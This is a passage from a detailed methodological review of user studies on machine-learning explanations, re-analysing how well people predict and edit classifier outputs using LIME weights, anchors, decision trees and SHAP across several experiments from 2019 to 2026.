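The composite group's result is another reason for caution. Its members saw LIME's weights along with an anchor and two other explanations, yet they improved by only 0.33 points on the income records. If seeing the weights leads to an 11-point improvement, this group should have shown some of it. The extra material may have distracted them or been too much to remember, or the LIME group may have done unusually well by luck, but the groups were too small to tell which.

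A group with an unluckily low first score will tend to improve even without help, which could cause error. Hase and Bansal reduced this risk with a statistical model that pulls each group's first score towards the overall average. They also checked the groups with the largest improvements, and none had started more than 1.15 points below average.

Accuracy rose with all five methods in the counterfactual test, by an average of 6.1 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input, and the same could be true of the other methods. But a second attempt at the same 32 edits might have raised scores even without an explanation. The second attempt doesn't bias the comparison between LIME and anchors, because both groups had one.

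People still found it hard to predict the model's output on film reviews. Their best average accuracy after seeing explanations was 66.5%, with the composite method, compared with 50% for guessing. LIME and anchors both describe a review by its individual words. In the talk, Hase and Bansal suggest that single words are probably not the best features for explaining this kind of model.

### Did LIME beat anchors?

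Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, a paper on using software to stand in for participants, that LIME improved people's forward predictions more than twice as much as any other method did. The accuracies they list, 81.9% for LIME, 75.8% for anchors and 70.7% without explanations, are for income records and combine both tests. In the forward test alone, LIME's improvement across both types of data was 5.70 points and not statistically significant.

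"More than twice" is correct for the income records if we compare only the estimates, which are 11.25 points for LIME and 5.27 for the next-best method. But both estimates are very uncertain. LIME's true effect could be as small as 2.4 points, and the effect of anchors could be as large as 13.6.

It is also easy to compare the two p-values and conclude that LIME works and anchors don't. Each p-value only compares a method with no improvement. To find out whether LIME beat anchors, one has to estimate the difference between their improvements, which Hase and Bansal did not report. If the two groups are independent, the half-width of the interval for the difference is

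√(8.83² + 8.58²) ≈ 12.3

The difference between LIME and anchors is 11.25 − 5.01 = 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +19. The data are compatible with a large advantage for LIME, no difference, or a modest advantage for anchors.

The same calculation for the other columns gives:

| Comparison | LIME's improvement minus anchors' | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Income records | +6.2 | −6 to +19 |
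| Film reviews | −0.7 | −14 to +13 |
| Forward test | +4.8 | −9 to +19 |
| Counterfactual test | −0.4 | −14 to +13 |

The groups were not fully independent, because they predicted the same items and Hase and Bansal pooled information about first-round scores. If some items became easier for both groups in the second round, the true interval for the difference would be narrower. But the interval on income records would exclude zero only if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation above about 0.74, which seems unlikely because most or all of the people in each group were not in the other.

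There is also reason to think the intervals are too narrow. Hase and Bansal calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of participants and items from the original data and records how much the result varies. With three participants, there are only ten different groups to draw, and the method understates the variation between people by about a third. A fourth or fifth participant unusually good at the task could have changed the ranking.

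If LIME really is 6 points better, an experiment would need roughly eight times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 25 to 30 people per group and more test items. The 2020 study was designed to test whether each of five methods helps at all, and it had too few participants per method to rank two of them.

The study therefore did not reproduce the 2018 advantage for anchors, but it did not show an advantage for LIME either. When the 2018 students' blanks are filled in with guesses, LIME is about 5 points behind anchors with one explanation and 8 points ahead with two, and the study's interval for the income records includes both results. Hase and Bansal did not compare how long predictions took, so their study does not contradict the finding that people use anchors faster.

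### Ratings did not predict performance

Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The researchers told them to judge whether an explanation showed the reasons for an output, even if the output was wrong.

| Method | Average rating, income records | Average rating, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 ± 0.63 | 4.78 ± 1.47 |
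| Anchor | 4.99 ± 0.71 | 3.86 ± 0.59 |
| Prototype | 4.20 ± 0.82 | 4.45 ± 1.02 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 ± 1.14 | 3.85 ± 0.60 |
| Composite | 5.10 ± 1.04 | 4.47 ± 0.58 |

LIME had the highest average on both types of data, whereas most students in the 2018 study had preferred anchors. However, the questions were different. An anchor can help people make predictions yet reveal little about the reasons for an output, especially if it is a single word. The 2018 students had also used both forms and could compare them directly, while most participants in 2020 saw only one. The differences in 2020 are again uncertain. Assuming the groups are independent, LIME leads anchors by 0.37 ± 0.95 on income records and by 0.92 ± 1.58 on reviews.

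Participants gave higher ratings when the model's output was correct, by 0.45 on income records and 0.32 on reviews. Hase and Bansal report that neither difference is significant and conclude that people rated the explanations rather than the model. That conclusion is less secure for income records, because treating the published intervals as independent gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the difference.

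Hase and Bansal checked whether people in the counterfactual test were more often right on items whose explanations they rated highly, to see whether ratings could replace prediction tests. They found no clear relationship. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy associated with a rating of 5 rather than 4 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 for income records.

The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out a relationship. If accuracy rose by 5 points with each step in rating, people would be about 15 points more accurate on items with an explanation they rated 6 than on those they rated 3, which would make ratings quite useful. Still, anyone who wants to use ratings to choose between explanation methods has to show that they track performance, and these data provide no evidence of that. The composite method, for example, had the second-highest rating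 on income records but the smallest improvement.

Hase and Shen raised a similar concern in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (2021). Researchers often judge a model's explanations by comparing them with explanations written by people, which may reward methods for being convincing instead of truthful.

### Memory, odd sentences and unselected examples

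Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned when they reached the prediction phases of the forward test. With LIME, they had seen 16 lists of five weights, or 80 numbers. With anchors, they had seen up to 16 rules. It is hard to say which form is harder to remember. A single rule is easier to memorize than a single list, but the lists may leave a general impression, such as that capital gains usually push the output towards a high income. Anchors led in the 2018 study and LIME led in the 2020 test. Memory may explain that change as much as forced answers do, because the 2018 students had only one or two explanations to apply.

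The edited reviews were often unnatural. The "bittersweet" review, for example, ended up describing a film as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend such items, arguing that a model produces some output for any text and that a full test of understanding should include strange inputs. But neither a participant's knowledge of language nor an explanation based on more ordinary versions of the review helps much with a sentence no reviewer would write. The weak results for text may therefore understate how well explanations work on real reviews.

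Hase and Bansal also did not select explained examples for coverage, although methods for this exist for both LIME and anchors. The other explanation types have no comparable notion of coverage, and they were unsure that selection would help with text. They acknowledge that LIME and anchors might have done better in the forward test with selected examples. Ribeiro and colleagues found in their 2016 simulations on tabular data that selecting examples greatly increased coverage at the same precision.

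Selecting which anchors to show could also have left participants with much less to remember. If each of 16 anchors applied to a tenth of the income records and they overlapped only by chance, together they would cover about 81% of the records. The real figure would be lower, because anchors for similar people overlap more than that. Two well-chosen anchors can cover most of the records, as in the 2016 simulations, and a participant would have only two rules to remember instead of 16.

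## The 2026 comparison of decision trees and linear weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a classifier's outputs using a decision tree, a list of weights or a mix of the two. Participants did best with the tree on mushroom data when they could see the explanation, and with the weights on wine data when they had to remember it. The tree and the weights were both global surrogates, meaning that each was a single simple model that imitated the classifier on every input. Anchors and LIME explain one output at a time, so the results apply to them only partly.

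### Global and local explanations

A decision tree is a flowchart that tests one attribute at a time. Each path from the top (the root) to an endpoint (a leaf) is an if-then rule. Every record follows exactly one path, so the tree always gives a prediction, whereas an anchor gives none when a condition fails. The weights came from a logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute's value by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant. The sign of the total determines which of the two outputs the model predicts.

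Since both forms cover all records, nobody has to decide how to treat a record that the explanation doesn't cover. That decision had a large effect on the ranking in 2018 and may have affected it in 2020. The 2026 experiment therefore tests more directly whether people find it easier to check conditions or to add up a score. But it can't test whether people notice when a local explanation stops applying.

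Readers also have to use global and local weights differently. They only need to add the contributions in a LIME list, whereas they must first multiply global factors by the record's values. But there is only one global list to learn. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) note that a person would have to remember n factors for a global explanation, but N × n for local explanations of N records. They rate global explanations as easy to remember but less faithful to the classifier, and local ones as hard to remember but more faithful.

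A companion experiment shows how much this matters. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave people local weights from LIME or SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide a model's output among its features. They tested them with and without the weights in view, and also tested a group that never saw an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Data and method | Local weights shown | Local weights from memory | Never had an explanation |
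|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 85.8 | 79.7 | 68.4 |
| Forest cover, SHAP | 94.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Wine, LIME | 83.8 | 66.7 | 61.3 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because participants saw the weights for the same record they were predicting, and those weights nearly add up to the answer. Without the weights, accuracy on the forest data fell by 38 points, to slightly below that of people who had never seen any weights. Even if people remember a global list of weights well, they may not remember what they read in a series of LIME lists.

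### How people predict with each form

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 24 undergraduates, who thought aloud while they worked with wine or mushroom records. Each student used both forms of explanation, making ten predictions and ten edits with each. On every item, the student answered first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers called the two outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students could not rely on their ideas about good wine or poisonous mushrooms. They identified seven strategies in the transcripts, three for predicting and four for editing.

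One invented wine can illustrate all seven. It has 10.0% alcohol, 0.60 grams per litre of acetic acid (which the study calls "vinegar taint") and 0.60 grams per litre of sulphates. The factors below are also invented.

| Attribute | Value | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 10.0 | +2 | +20.0 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.60 | −10 | −6.0 |
| Sulphates | 0.60 | +6 | +3.6 |
| Constant | | | −20.0 |
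| Total | | | −2.4 |

The total is negative, so the weights predict Type 1. Students saw the values and factors while predicting, but had to work out the contributions and the total themselves.

Some did so by **approximate calculation**. They multiplied and added, but rounded the numbers and skipped attributes that contributed little. For this wine, a student might notice that the alcohol and the constant cancel out, and that −6 outweighs roughly +4, which gives the correct answer, Type 1. Rounding fails when the total is close to zero. If the wine had 11.1% alcohol, the exact total would be −0.2, but rounding each contribution to a whole number gives 22 − 6 + 4 − 20 = 0, which doesn't indicate either type. One student said the exact mathematics was too complicated for them in such cases.

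Others **judged the contributions by eye**, a strategy the researchers call feature attribution. A bar beside each value showed whether it was high or low. For the example wine, the alcohol bar would be about a quarter full, the vinegar bar two thirds full and the sulphates bar a little under a third full. A student who knows that alcohol and sulphates push towards Type 2 and vinegar towards Type 1 can see without arithmetic that all three values favour Type 1.

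This works because a wine with every bar half full would have a total close to zero, so judging bars as "high" or "low" already accounts for the constant. The method is less reliable when some bars suggest a higher total and others a lower one, because the reader must then judge which attribute matters most, and the size of the factors can be misleading. Sulphates have a factor three times as large as alcohol's, but in the study's wines they ranged only from about 0.5 to 0.85, while alcohol ranged from 9.3 to 12. Moving alcohol across its whole range therefore changes the total by 5.4 points, compared with 2.1 for sulphates.

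Students may have learned this method from the tutorial for the weight explanation, which recommended it as a possible shortcut. The tutorial's wine example was that high vinegar taint usually leads to Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high. The tree tutorial explained how to follow a path but did not summarize what the tree had learned.

With the tree, students predicted in only one way, by walking down it from the root. The thresholds in the tree below come from two paths that a student described. The leaves on the other paths are invented.

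- Is alcohol below 11%?
  - Yes: is vinegar taint below 0.33?
    - Yes: Type 2 if alcohol is above 9.8%, otherwise Type 1.
    - No: Type 1.
  - No: is vinegar taint below 0.56?
    - Yes: Type 2 if sulphates are above 0.5, otherwise Type 1.
    - No: Type 1.

The example wine has less than 11% alcohol and more than 0.33 of vinegar taint, so it reaches Type 1 after two comparisons. The student needs no arithmetic and can ignore the sulphates.

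It is easy to make mistakes when following the tree from memory. One student compared a wine with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72, and another sometimes could not recall which attribute came next. In the example tree, a wine with 10% alcohol and 0.45 of vinegar taint is Type 1. A student who mixes up the two vinegar thresholds and uses 0.56 on the left-hand branch will go on to the alcohol test and wrongly answer Type 2. A student who judges by eye needs only the direction of each attribute and a rough idea of its importance. Forgetting sulphates would not change the answer for the example wine.

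Approximate calculation from memory is harder because it requires knowing the actual factors. One student was confident of remembering all of them. Another could recall only that the factor for bruises, a mushroom attribute, was −500.

The interviews show that people use these strategies, but not how often or how well. The experimenters partly guided the students, so they did not report the students' scores.

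### How people edit a record

In the editing task, students had to change one attribute as little as possible so that the classifier would give the other output.

In **inverse calculation**, a student works backward from the total to find how much to change one attribute. The example wine needs 2.4 more points to reach zero. A student would typically pick the attribute with the largest factor, vinegar taint, and divide 2.4 by 10 to get 0.24. Lowering vinegar taint from 0.60 to just under 0.36 changes the prediction. One student did the same with a mushroom whose total was 290, dividing by the height factor of 90 and deciding to reduce the height by 4.

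Not every attribute can supply the missing points. Sulphates would have to rise by 0.4, to 1.0, and even at 0.85 the total would still be −0.9. One student moved alcohol to its minimum, and the sign of the total still did not change. Students could not do inverse calculation without seeing the explanation.

They could still make an inverse judgement by eye. A student who remembers that alcohol has a strong positive effect might raise its slider until the change feels large enough. Stopping at 11% leaves the example wine's total at −0.4, while 11.5% brings it to +0.6. She doesn't know exactly where to stop, so her success depends on how far she moves the slider.

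With a tree, students changed an attribute so that it **crossed a threshold**, either at the root or at the last test before the leaf. The researchers count both versions as one of their seven strategies. For the example wine, the last test is whether vinegar taint is below 0.33. Lowering vinegar taint to 0.32 leads to the second alcohol test, which the wine passes, so the tree now predicts Type 2.

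Crossing the root threshold takes less thought, because the student can make the same change each time without following the path. One student liked it for that reason and found the threshold easy to remember. But the new branch may lead to the same output as the old one. If the example wine's alcohol rises above 11%, the wine reaches the right-hand vinegar test, fails it with a value of 0.60 and is classified as Type 1 again.

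The last strategy, which students used with both forms, was to **repeat an earlier edit**. Suppose the previous wine had 0.50 of vinegar taint and 0.60 of sulphates, and raising its alcohol above 11% made it Type 2. The same edit fails on the example wine, as just described. Students got no feedback on their edits, so they would have had no warning that a repeated edit had stopped working or had never worked.

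### The main experiment

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 640 people online, of whom 340 passed a screening test on how to read the display and the explanations. Each participant worked with either wine or mushrooms and saw rules, weights, or a random mix of the two, with one type shown for each explained item. The explanations were either simple (a tree with two levels of tests or a list of three weights) or complex (a tree with three levels or a list of six weights).

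This design has twelve groups, averaging 28 people each. Combining the complexity levels gives about 57 people for each form on each data set, far more than in 2018 or 2020.

The classifier for each data set was a small neural network that used six attributes. The classifiers labeled 85.0% of wines and 78.2% of mushrooms correctly. Participants first made 40 predictions and learned the classifier's output after each one. They then edited 40 records without feedback. Half the items in each session came with the explanation. As in 2020, participants had to answer every item.

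The researchers chose records so that the classifier gave each output half the time and each surrogate agreed with the classifier on 90% of them. A participant who always followed the explanation would therefore score 90%, regardless of its form. Without this control, participants could have scored higher with one form simply because its surrogate matched the classifier more often.

Complexity had no significant effect, so the researchers left it out of their main comparisons. This does not mean that people can use explanations of any size equally well. A reader follows only one path through a tree, so going from two levels to three adds at most one comparison. Readers of weights often skip the small contributions anyway, as one student did with pH and sulphur dioxide. The researchers also fixed fidelity at 90%, which removed the usual benefit of a more complex surrogate, its ability to imitate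 the classifier more closely. The experiment therefore tested only whether the extra detail made the explanation harder to use.

### Reading an explanation and remembering it

The table shows prediction accuracy for the two pure forms. The researchers discuss only differences with a p-value below .005, which is stricter than the usual .05.

| Data and form | Explanation shown (%) | From memory (%) |
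|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6 | No significant difference from 65.6 |
| Wine, rules | 74.8 | 63.9 |
| Wine, weights | No significant difference from 72.3 | 72.3 |

Participants given rules scored 14.8 points lower on mushrooms and 10.9 points lower on wine when they could not see the tree. Participants given weights or the mix did about as well either way. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people can absorb weights more easily.

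The conclusion about rules is well supported, because the same people did worse without the tree on both data sets. The interviews suggest that this is because participants have to remember the attributes, their thresholds and the order of the tests, and a mistake near the top of the tree sends them down the wrong branch. This explanation would also fit the 2020 test, in which anchors added very little when participants worked from memory, although that result could easily be due to chance.

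The conclusion about weights needs more care, because a small difference between the two conditions may mean either that people remembered the weights or that they made little use of them even when they could see them. The second possibility is hard to dismiss for mushrooms. With the weights in view, participants scored 65.6%, 24 points below the score they would have got by adding the weights correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall when the list disappeared.

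On wine, the score of 72.3% from memory is better evidence that participants had learned something useful. It is 8.4 points above the score for rules from memory, and both groups saw the classifier's output after every prediction, so that feedback alone can't explain the result. The tutorial's shortcut may have contributed, though, because a participant who remembered only that one sentence about vinegar, alcohol and sulphates would know the direction of three of the six attributes. People with a tree would have had to work out a similar summary themselves.

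Even reading the tree produced more mistakes than one might expect. If participants were equally likely to follow the explanation whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would be

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

where a is the share of items on which they gave the same answer as the explanation. The second term appears because, with only two outputs, disagreeing with a wrong explanation gives the right answer. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, participants agreed with the visible tree on about 86% of mushrooms and 81% of wines. They agreed with the visible weights on about 70% of mushrooms. Some departures from the tree were probably slips, and others may have been deliberate, since the tutorial warned that the explanation would not always match the classifier.

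### What the items without explanations measure

All 340 participants saw explanations on half of the items, so the items without explanations measure how well people predict after using one. The experiment has no scores for people who never saw an explanation. They could have learned a good deal from the feedback alone, which amounted to 40 labelled examples by the end of the session.

This makes it impossible to say whether a remembered tree helps. Participants scored 63.9% from memory, but they might have scored the same or better with examples alone. Trying to recall a half-forgotten tree could even have distracted them from simpler patterns, such as the tendency of strong wines to be Type 2.

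In the CoAX experiment, people who never saw an explanation predicted 61.3% of wines correctly, only 2.6 percentage points less than people who had to remember a tree in the other study. This comparison is rough because Bin Rawshan and colleagues assigned only about one participant in seven to the group without explanations, or roughly 16 people for wine. They also used five attributes instead of six and gave feedback on only ten training items per session. With feedback throughout, people without explanations would probably have scored higher, which would make the apparent benefit of the remembered tree even smaller.

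The comparison between rules and weights doesn't depend on this baseline, because both groups had the same records and feedback. Without the baseline group, though, we can't tell whether the better form helped or the worse one did harm.

### Linear and nonlinear data

On the mushroom data, with the explanation in view, participants predicted the model's output 13.1 points more accurately with rules than with weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two likely reasons: the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, and the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear.

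In linear data, an attribute pushes the output in the same direction across its whole range. If more alcohol always makes Type 2 more likely, a single positive factor describes alcohol's effect well. But if the classifier assigned mushrooms of medium width to Type 1, and narrow and wide ones to Type 2, a single positive or negative factor for width would be wrong at one end of the range. A tree could test width twice and get all three groups right.

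The smaller tree can't explain much of the gap between the two groups on mushrooms. Participants with a visible tree did only 3.9 points better on mushrooms than on wine, so most of their lead over the weights group on mushrooms comes from that group doing badly.

Linearity is a more plausible reason, but it can't have worked by making the weights less accurate on the test mushrooms. The weights agreed with the classifier on 90% of them, the same as for wine, because the researchers had selected the records to ensure this. On those records, the weights were as good a guide to the classifier as the tree was, so participants must have had difficulty applying them. Nonlinearity might have made this harder indirectly, by giving participants feedback that conflicted with their sense of what each attribute did. One student described correcting that sense after an item showed that sulphates mattered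 more than expected. But the mushroom factors may also have been awkward to use for reasons unrelated to linearity, such as the size of the numbers.

Rules led on mushrooms when participants could see the explanation, and weights led on wine when they couldn't, so the two data sets don't show a complete reversal under the same conditions. When participants could see the explanation on wine, the two forms were probably close, since rules scored 74.8% and the weights group scored about the same as the 72.3% it got from memory. The experiment shows that the advantage of rules depends on the data, but not that weights beat rules on linear data when people can read both.

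The wine and mushroom data sets differ in many ways besides linearity, and two data sets are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of linearity. Researchers could test the effect of linearity directly with artificial data that vary only in how linear the classifier is.

### Edits to wines and mushrooms

The strongest result in favour of weights comes from the editing task. On wine, participants with weights changed the classifier's output in 43.6% of their attempts, compared with 26.8% for participants with rules. On mushrooms, the two forms did not differ significantly.

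The chance level is 50% for predictions, but not for these percentages. A random edit might only rarely change the output, and some records may have no single change that works. The researchers do not say how often random edits would have succeeded, so it is unclear whether 26.8% is better or worse than guessing.

Differences in fidelity could still have affected this comparison, despite the selection of records. The selection ensured that each surrogate matched the classifier on 90% of the original records, but an edit creates a new record, often close to the surrogate's boundary between the two outputs. If the classifier's boundary is somewhere else, an edit can be correct according to the explanation and still fail.

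This seems to have happened more with the wine tree than with the wine weights. In simulations with CoXAM, a cognitive model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to their participants' answers, edits that crossed a visible tree threshold changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the classifier's only 33%. Edits judged by eye from visible weights changed the linear surrogate's output 56% of the time and the classifier's 50%. On mushrooms, the gap was at least 20 points for both forms. Linearity is a good explanation for this pattern, because a linear surrogate can place its boundary roughly correctly only if the classifier's own boundary is close to linear.

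The instructions made the tree's problem worse. Participants had to change the attribute "just enough", and a tree gives an exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is 11% alcohol, but the classifier switches at 11.4%. A participant with the tree stops at 11.1% and fails, while one with only a general sense that alcohol matters might go to 11.5% and succeed. Participants with rules did make smaller changes. The score counted only whether the output changed, so it favoured people who went further than the explanation required.

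Participants did worse on edits than on predictions, which the researchers attribute to the need to reason backwards. That is probably part of the reason, but the two scores are hard to compare. Guessing gets half of the predictions right, and only predictions came with feedback. Everyone also did the edits after 40 predictions, so practice or fatigue could have affected their edit scores.

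## Other experiments that compare explanation forms

Three more experiments compare rules with weights, each with a different task. Participants did better with rules when they had to identify the features an explanation relied on or work through a model by hand. Neither form clearly helped when they decided on loan applications with a model's output on the screen.

### Picking out the features that mattered

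In his doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) tested LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations on 280 people recruited through an online platform. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Half the participants judged people's weight category from 15 attributes, such as family history and exercise. The other half judged defendants' risk of reoffending from eight attributes. For each data set, a neural network sorted the records into four ordered categories, with 78% accuracy on weight and 67% on reoffending.

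Participants saw one of the three explanation types, either as text or as a chart, or they saw the network's output without an explanation. This made seven groups of 20 people for each data set. Everyone worked through four records, one for each category the network could choose:

1. They made their own estimate and rated their confidence in it.
2. They saw the network's output and, except in the control group, an explanation.
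3. From the full list of attributes, they selected those they thought the network had used.
4. They could revise their estimate, then rated their confidence again and how well they understood the output.

Delaunay scored participants' selections on precision, the share of selected attributes that were in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's attributes that the participant selected. For example, if the explanation has two attributes and a participant selects three, including only one of those two, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

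On the weight data, median precision was 0.9 with rules. It was above 0.5 with LIME on both data sets, and about 0.3 with counterfactual explanations, no better than in the control group. The type of explanation had a significant effect on precision on both data sets (p < .001), but this only shows that the types are not all the same. The low scores for counterfactual explanations could produce that result even if rules and LIME did not differ. Delaunay names rules as the best type for precision only on the weight data, where their lead over LIME is large.

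Random guessing gives lower precision when an explanation is shorter, so the scoring did not favour rules for being short. In the thesis's example from the weight data, the LIME explanation highlights five of the 15 attributes, the anchor three and the counterfactual explanation two. Someone selecting attributes at random would average a precision of 33% with LIME, 20% with the anchor and 13% with the counterfactual explanation.

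LIME had another disadvantage, though. A rule either includes an attribute or leaves it out, but LIME gave every attribute a weight, so Delaunay had to decide which ones counted as part of the explanation. His chart listed attributes in order of size until one had less than half the weight of the one before it, then combined that attribute and all later ones into a single bar called "Other features". With weights of 20, 12, 7 and 4, the chart would list all four attributes, but with 20, 12, 5 and 4, it would list only the first two. The named attributes were apparently the correct answers, so a participant who selected the third attribute would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though its weight had only fallen from 7 to 5.

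The test also measured agreement with the explanation, regardless of which attributes the network had used, so a participant who copied every attribute from a misleading explanation would get a perfect score. Delaunay acknowledges that asking people to reproduce the model's output on other examples could measure a deeper understanding. His results therefore show that people can extract the contents of a rule more accurately than those of a weight list. They need to extract this information before they can use either form to predict the model's output.

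Participants made many mistakes even on this simple task. Delaunay suggests that some distrusted the explanation and chose the attributes they themselves considered important, while others expected the network to be more complicated than the explanation implied. Either tendency would also hurt predictions. For example, someone who thinks diet must matter will hesitate to apply a rule that leaves it out.

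Delaunay says people added many attributes of their own when shown counterfactual explanations because these explanations imply nothing about the attributes they leave out. Rules may discourage such additions because they imply that, once their conditions hold, the other attributes rarely change the output.

The rules in this experiment were also more informative than ordinary anchors, which have a single precision for the whole rule. One rule for the output "obese" had three conditions: a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26, and no physical activity. The chart showed that the first condition alone predicted the output with 50% confidence, the first two with 71%, and all three with 90%. Participants could see how much each condition added, much as they could with a list of weights. The high precision may be due partly to the short list and its helpful numbers, and less to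 the if-then form. One participant who was shown rules still asked for more information on "which specific characteristics had the most weighting".

Rules did not save a significant amount of time on either data set, unlike in the 2018 study. This could be because students with LIME in 2018 had to combine weights to reach a prediction, whereas Delaunay's participants only had to find and select the attributes.

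Participants' own ratings, both during the task and in a questionnaire at the end, did not correlate with their precision or recall. On the weight data, participants given rules rated their understanding higher during the task, but the final questionnaire showed no difference between the explanation types. The control group rated its understanding at around 4 out of 5 on the weight data. When Delaunay asked what was good or bad about the explanation, some people in that group didn't seem to notice that they hadn't had one.

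### Running the model by hand

An explanation can mislead people by imitating the model badly. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, avoided this problem by showing people the models themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved an addition problem correctly and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

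Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The researchers trained these models on artificial data with two to five attributes named with letters, so general knowledge didn't help. Participants first worked out a model's output for one input, then answered a what-if question by predicting the output after a small change to one attribute. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half the changes altered the output, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

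The tree was a flowchart, and the regression was a worksheet with blanks for each multiplication and the total. For the what-if question, participants could see their completed worksheet but had no blanks for redoing the calculation. The table gives the percentage of participants who answered correctly.

| Model | Original input (%) | What-if question (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
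| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |

Participants answered correctly more often with the tree than with the regression, by 13 percentage points on the original input and 15 on the what-if question. With 930 people, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. If every participant either knew the answer or guessed at random, scores of 77.1% for the tree and 63.7% for the regression mean that about 54% could run the tree and about 27% could run the regression.

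The worksheet made the regression harder than it needed to be. After adding the contributions and a constant, participants had to calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have skipped this step and looked at the sign of the total. Nothing on the worksheet mentioned the shortcut.

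Participants also had to do awkward multiplications. In one example, an attribute had a value of −220 and a weight of −0.09, so it contributed +19.8. A participant who missed one minus sign would get −19.8, an error of almost 40 in the total. LIME lists require only addition, so the gap between the tree and the regression probably overstates how much harder LIME lists are to use than rules.

The trees weren't especially simple either, since Slack and colleagues put no limit on their depth. In one example, one input passed through five tests and another through ten. They also counted the operations a computer performs for each input, 17 for the shorter path and 32 for the longer one, and participants' accuracy on the trees fell as this number rose. The regression and the neural network showed no clear trend, but their operation counts varied less. In six earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues,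 which Slack's team cites, more complex sets of rules made 900 participants slower without significantly reducing their accuracy. An anchor with two or three conditions should be easier to check than most paths through these trees.

One might expect weights to do better on the what-if question, because the participant can start from the old total and needs just one multiplication, while a reader of a tree may have to follow a different path. For example, if an attribute has a weight of 0.2 and its value rises by 10, the total rises by 2, and the output changes only if the total crosses zero.

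Participants did about as well on the what-if question as on the original input, with both the tree and the regression. The simplest account is that some people could answer both questions and everyone else guessed. For the regression, this would mean that about 254 people knew both answers and 676 guessed, and a quarter of the guessers would get both right by luck. The expected number of people with two correct answers is then 423, and the actual number was 425. For the tree, the same calculation gives about 610, and the actual number was 594. Weights therefore gave no visible advantage in predicting the effect of a change.

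In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, weights had an advantage when participants edited wines. Those participants had to find a change that would alter the output, whereas Slack's team chose the change for its participants. A weight's direction and size help people choose which attribute to edit, but this is no use to someone who only has to work out what a given edit does.

The 2026 results for mushrooms agree with Slack's. In both experiments, people followed a visible tree more reliably than they added up a weighted sum, though they made many mistakes with both forms.

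### Deciding with the model's output in view

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people, in six groups of about 48, accept or reject loan applications with eleven attributes. One group had no help. Another saw a machine-learning model's output, its confidence in that output, and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this and one type of explanation: SHAP weights, an anchor, three similar applications, or three altered versions of the application. Participants first practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

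A decision was correct if it matched the outcome recorded in the data, whatever the model had recommended. Unlike in forward simulation, participants could already see the model's output, so being able to predict it didn't help them. They needed to recognize when it was wrong, as it was for three of the eight applications. Neither explanation form is well suited to that. An anchor with 95% precision shows that the model gives the same output for nearly all applicants who meet the anchor's conditions, but that output may be wrong for many of them. SHAP weights show what pushed the model towards its output, but not whether the output was right.

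No explanation type improved accuracy at the .01 significance level that Cau and Spano had set. SHAP came fairly close (p = .035), and counterfactual explanations came closer (p = .015). With SHAP, the estimated odds of a correct decision were about 40% higher than with no help, which would take someone from 50% correct to 58%. Anchors had no comparable effect, but the researchers did not test SHAP directly against anchors, so these results do not show which of the two helps more. They state in the abstract that counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, but this conclusion comes from an analysis they added after the planned tests.

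Participants made the correct decision on about 52% of the eight applications, while always following the model would have scored 62.5%. When the model was wrong, participants agreed with it 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the application, and they often rejected correct outputs that came with low confidence. High stated confidence made people significantly more likely to agree with the model, a clearer effect on their decisions than any of the four explanation types had.

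### Text against charts

Delaunay examined eight explanation toolkits and found that they usually present weights as a bar chart and rules as text. An experiment that compares these usual versions can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of its display, so he presented each type of explanation both ways.

Whether explanations were shown as text or charts had no significant effect on precision, but it did affect recall on the weight data. Participants with rules or LIME found more of the relevant attributes when they read text, while those with counterfactual explanations found more with charts. On the same data set, charts also made people more confident in their revised estimates if their first estimate had differed from the network's.

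These display effects are uncertain. Delaunay published 108 significance tests, and nine gave a p-value below .05. If nothing in the experiment had any effect, about five would fall below .05 by chance. The three strongest results, with p-values below .001, all concern the type of explanation. The display effects are among the other six, and none of them appeared on the reoffending data. Charts for rules were also less familiar than charts for weights, and Delaunay tested only one design for each. A better chart of the rules might have helped people as much as text did.

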